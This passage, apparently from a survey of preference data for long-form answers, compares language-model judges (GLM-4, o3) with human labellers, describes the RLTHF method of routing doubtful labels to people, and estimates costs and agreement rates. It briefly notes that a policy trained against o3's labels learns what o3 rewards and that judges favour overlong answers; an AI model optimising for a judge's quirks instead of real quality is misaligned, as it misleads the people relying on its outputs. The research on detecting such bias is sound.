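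Their alternative breaks the judgment into smaller tasks and averages four scores from 0 to 10. GLM-4 rates helpfulness and logic from the question and answer alone. For faithfulness, it splits the answer into statements, retrieves the five most relevant short passages for each, and scores each statement 1 if the passages fully support it, ½ if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. An answer with six supported statements, one partly supported and one unsupported scores 10 × 6.5 / 8, or about 8.1. For completeness, GLM-4 goes through the document in sections, extracts everything relevant to the question, and checks whether the answer covers it.

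This procedure agreed with people 66.2% of the time. Leaving out either faithfulness or completeness lowered the figure to 57.8%, so most of the gain came from consulting the document. Scoring each answer takes tens of calls to the language model. The researchers scored ten answers to each question to find the best and the worst, so a single training pair required hundreds of calls.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs with DPO. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained model's answers 54% of the time and the original's 8%, and judged the rest ties. The share of factual statements that the document supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%. But the answers also grew from about 22 statements to 33, so the average number of unsupported statements per answer rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.3.

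*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger judge, OpenAI's o3, to label 33,000 pairs. A third of the pairs answer questions from WebGLM, a dataset that includes reference material from the web for each question. The rest describe restaurants or summarise news articles. o3 compared each pair on invented claims, completeness, wordiness and, for the questions, citations. It put more weight on the first two and then gave an overall verdict. Each label is the majority of three such verdicts.

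To check the labels, three people with journalism training judged 100 pairs of each kind. Their majority choice matched o3's on 77% of the question-answering pairs, 83% of the restaurant pairs and 82% of the news pairs. These pairs may have been fairly easy, since the twelve models that wrote the answers ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters then learned to predict o3's choices. On new question-answering pairs it was right 80.2% of the time, while the best existing reward model managed 70.0%. Its agreement with people is likely to be lower, because errors accumulate from one step to the next. If its mistakes were independent of o3's, it would match people on about

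0.802 × 0.77 + 0.198 × 0.23 ≈ 66%

of pairs.

After PPO training with this reward model, the policy's answers to WebGLM questions beat the original model's answers 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used the best existing reward model. But o3 both supplied the labels and judged the answers, so the result shows that the policy learned what o3 rewards. No human evaluation tested whether people would agree. Such a test would be useful because GPT-4 gave high ratings to overlong ELI5 answers that human readers disliked.

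### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures failed, but they divided the budget without regard to which pairs needed a person. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find the pairs that a language model has probably judged wrongly:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, following written principles and a few examples.
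2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. For each pair, the reward model's score for the labelled loser is subtracted from its score for the labelled winner.
4. Pairs with large positive gaps keep their labels. Strongly negative gaps suggest a clear mistake, so the method reverses those labels automatically.
5. People judge pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones.
6. The reward model trains again on the corrected labels, and the process repeats.

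Suppose the language model labels the lively account of clever crows as better than the answer about leaving food in the same spot. A reward model that has learned from thousands of other labels that answers should address the question might score the lively account at 0.2 and the other answer at 1.2. The gap for this label is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, which marks the label as suspicious.

On chatbot conversations and summaries of Reddit posts, the method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than policies trained on the human labels alone. If the same share were enough for WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons, people would judge about 1,500 of them, and the cost at $16.50 an hour would fall from $59,000 to around $4,000.

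That saving depends on the language model's mistakes being exceptions, because the method flags labels that conflict with the general pattern. If the language model consistently favours long or confident answers, the reward model will learn that preference and the method won't flag the affected labels. Before the rest of the human work begins, people check less than 0.1% of the data, sampled from the labels that look most reliable. This should show whether the language model has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a mild bias. Long answers are a hard case for this reason, and the experiments didn't include them.

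A cheaper safeguard is to also have people judge a random sample of pairs. Judging 400 pairs whose AI labels looked reliable would cost roughly $1,100 at WebGPT's pace, and is enough to estimate the error rate among such labels to within about 5 percentage points. The judgments can also show whether the errors tend to favor longer answers.

### Where developers still use comparisons

*WorldPM* describes how the Qwen team, at one large developer, supplemented preference comparisons with forum votes. The team trained its reward model on forum votes first, then on a smaller set of preference comparisons, and then used the model to train policies with GRPO. Adding the stage with forum votes improved results on the company's internal tests by 4% to 8%.

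Some recent systems for long research reports have dropped human comparisons from the reward. DR Tulu, for example, learned from rubrics that language models wrote and applied. Others still use human judgments, but at a different stage. For a model trained in 2026 to write rubrics for research reports, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, almost 17,000 judgments in all. WebGPT's reward model learned from about as many in 2021. At 10 minutes each, making them would take around 2,800 hours. The true figure was probably higher, because reports take longer to read than WebGPT's answers.
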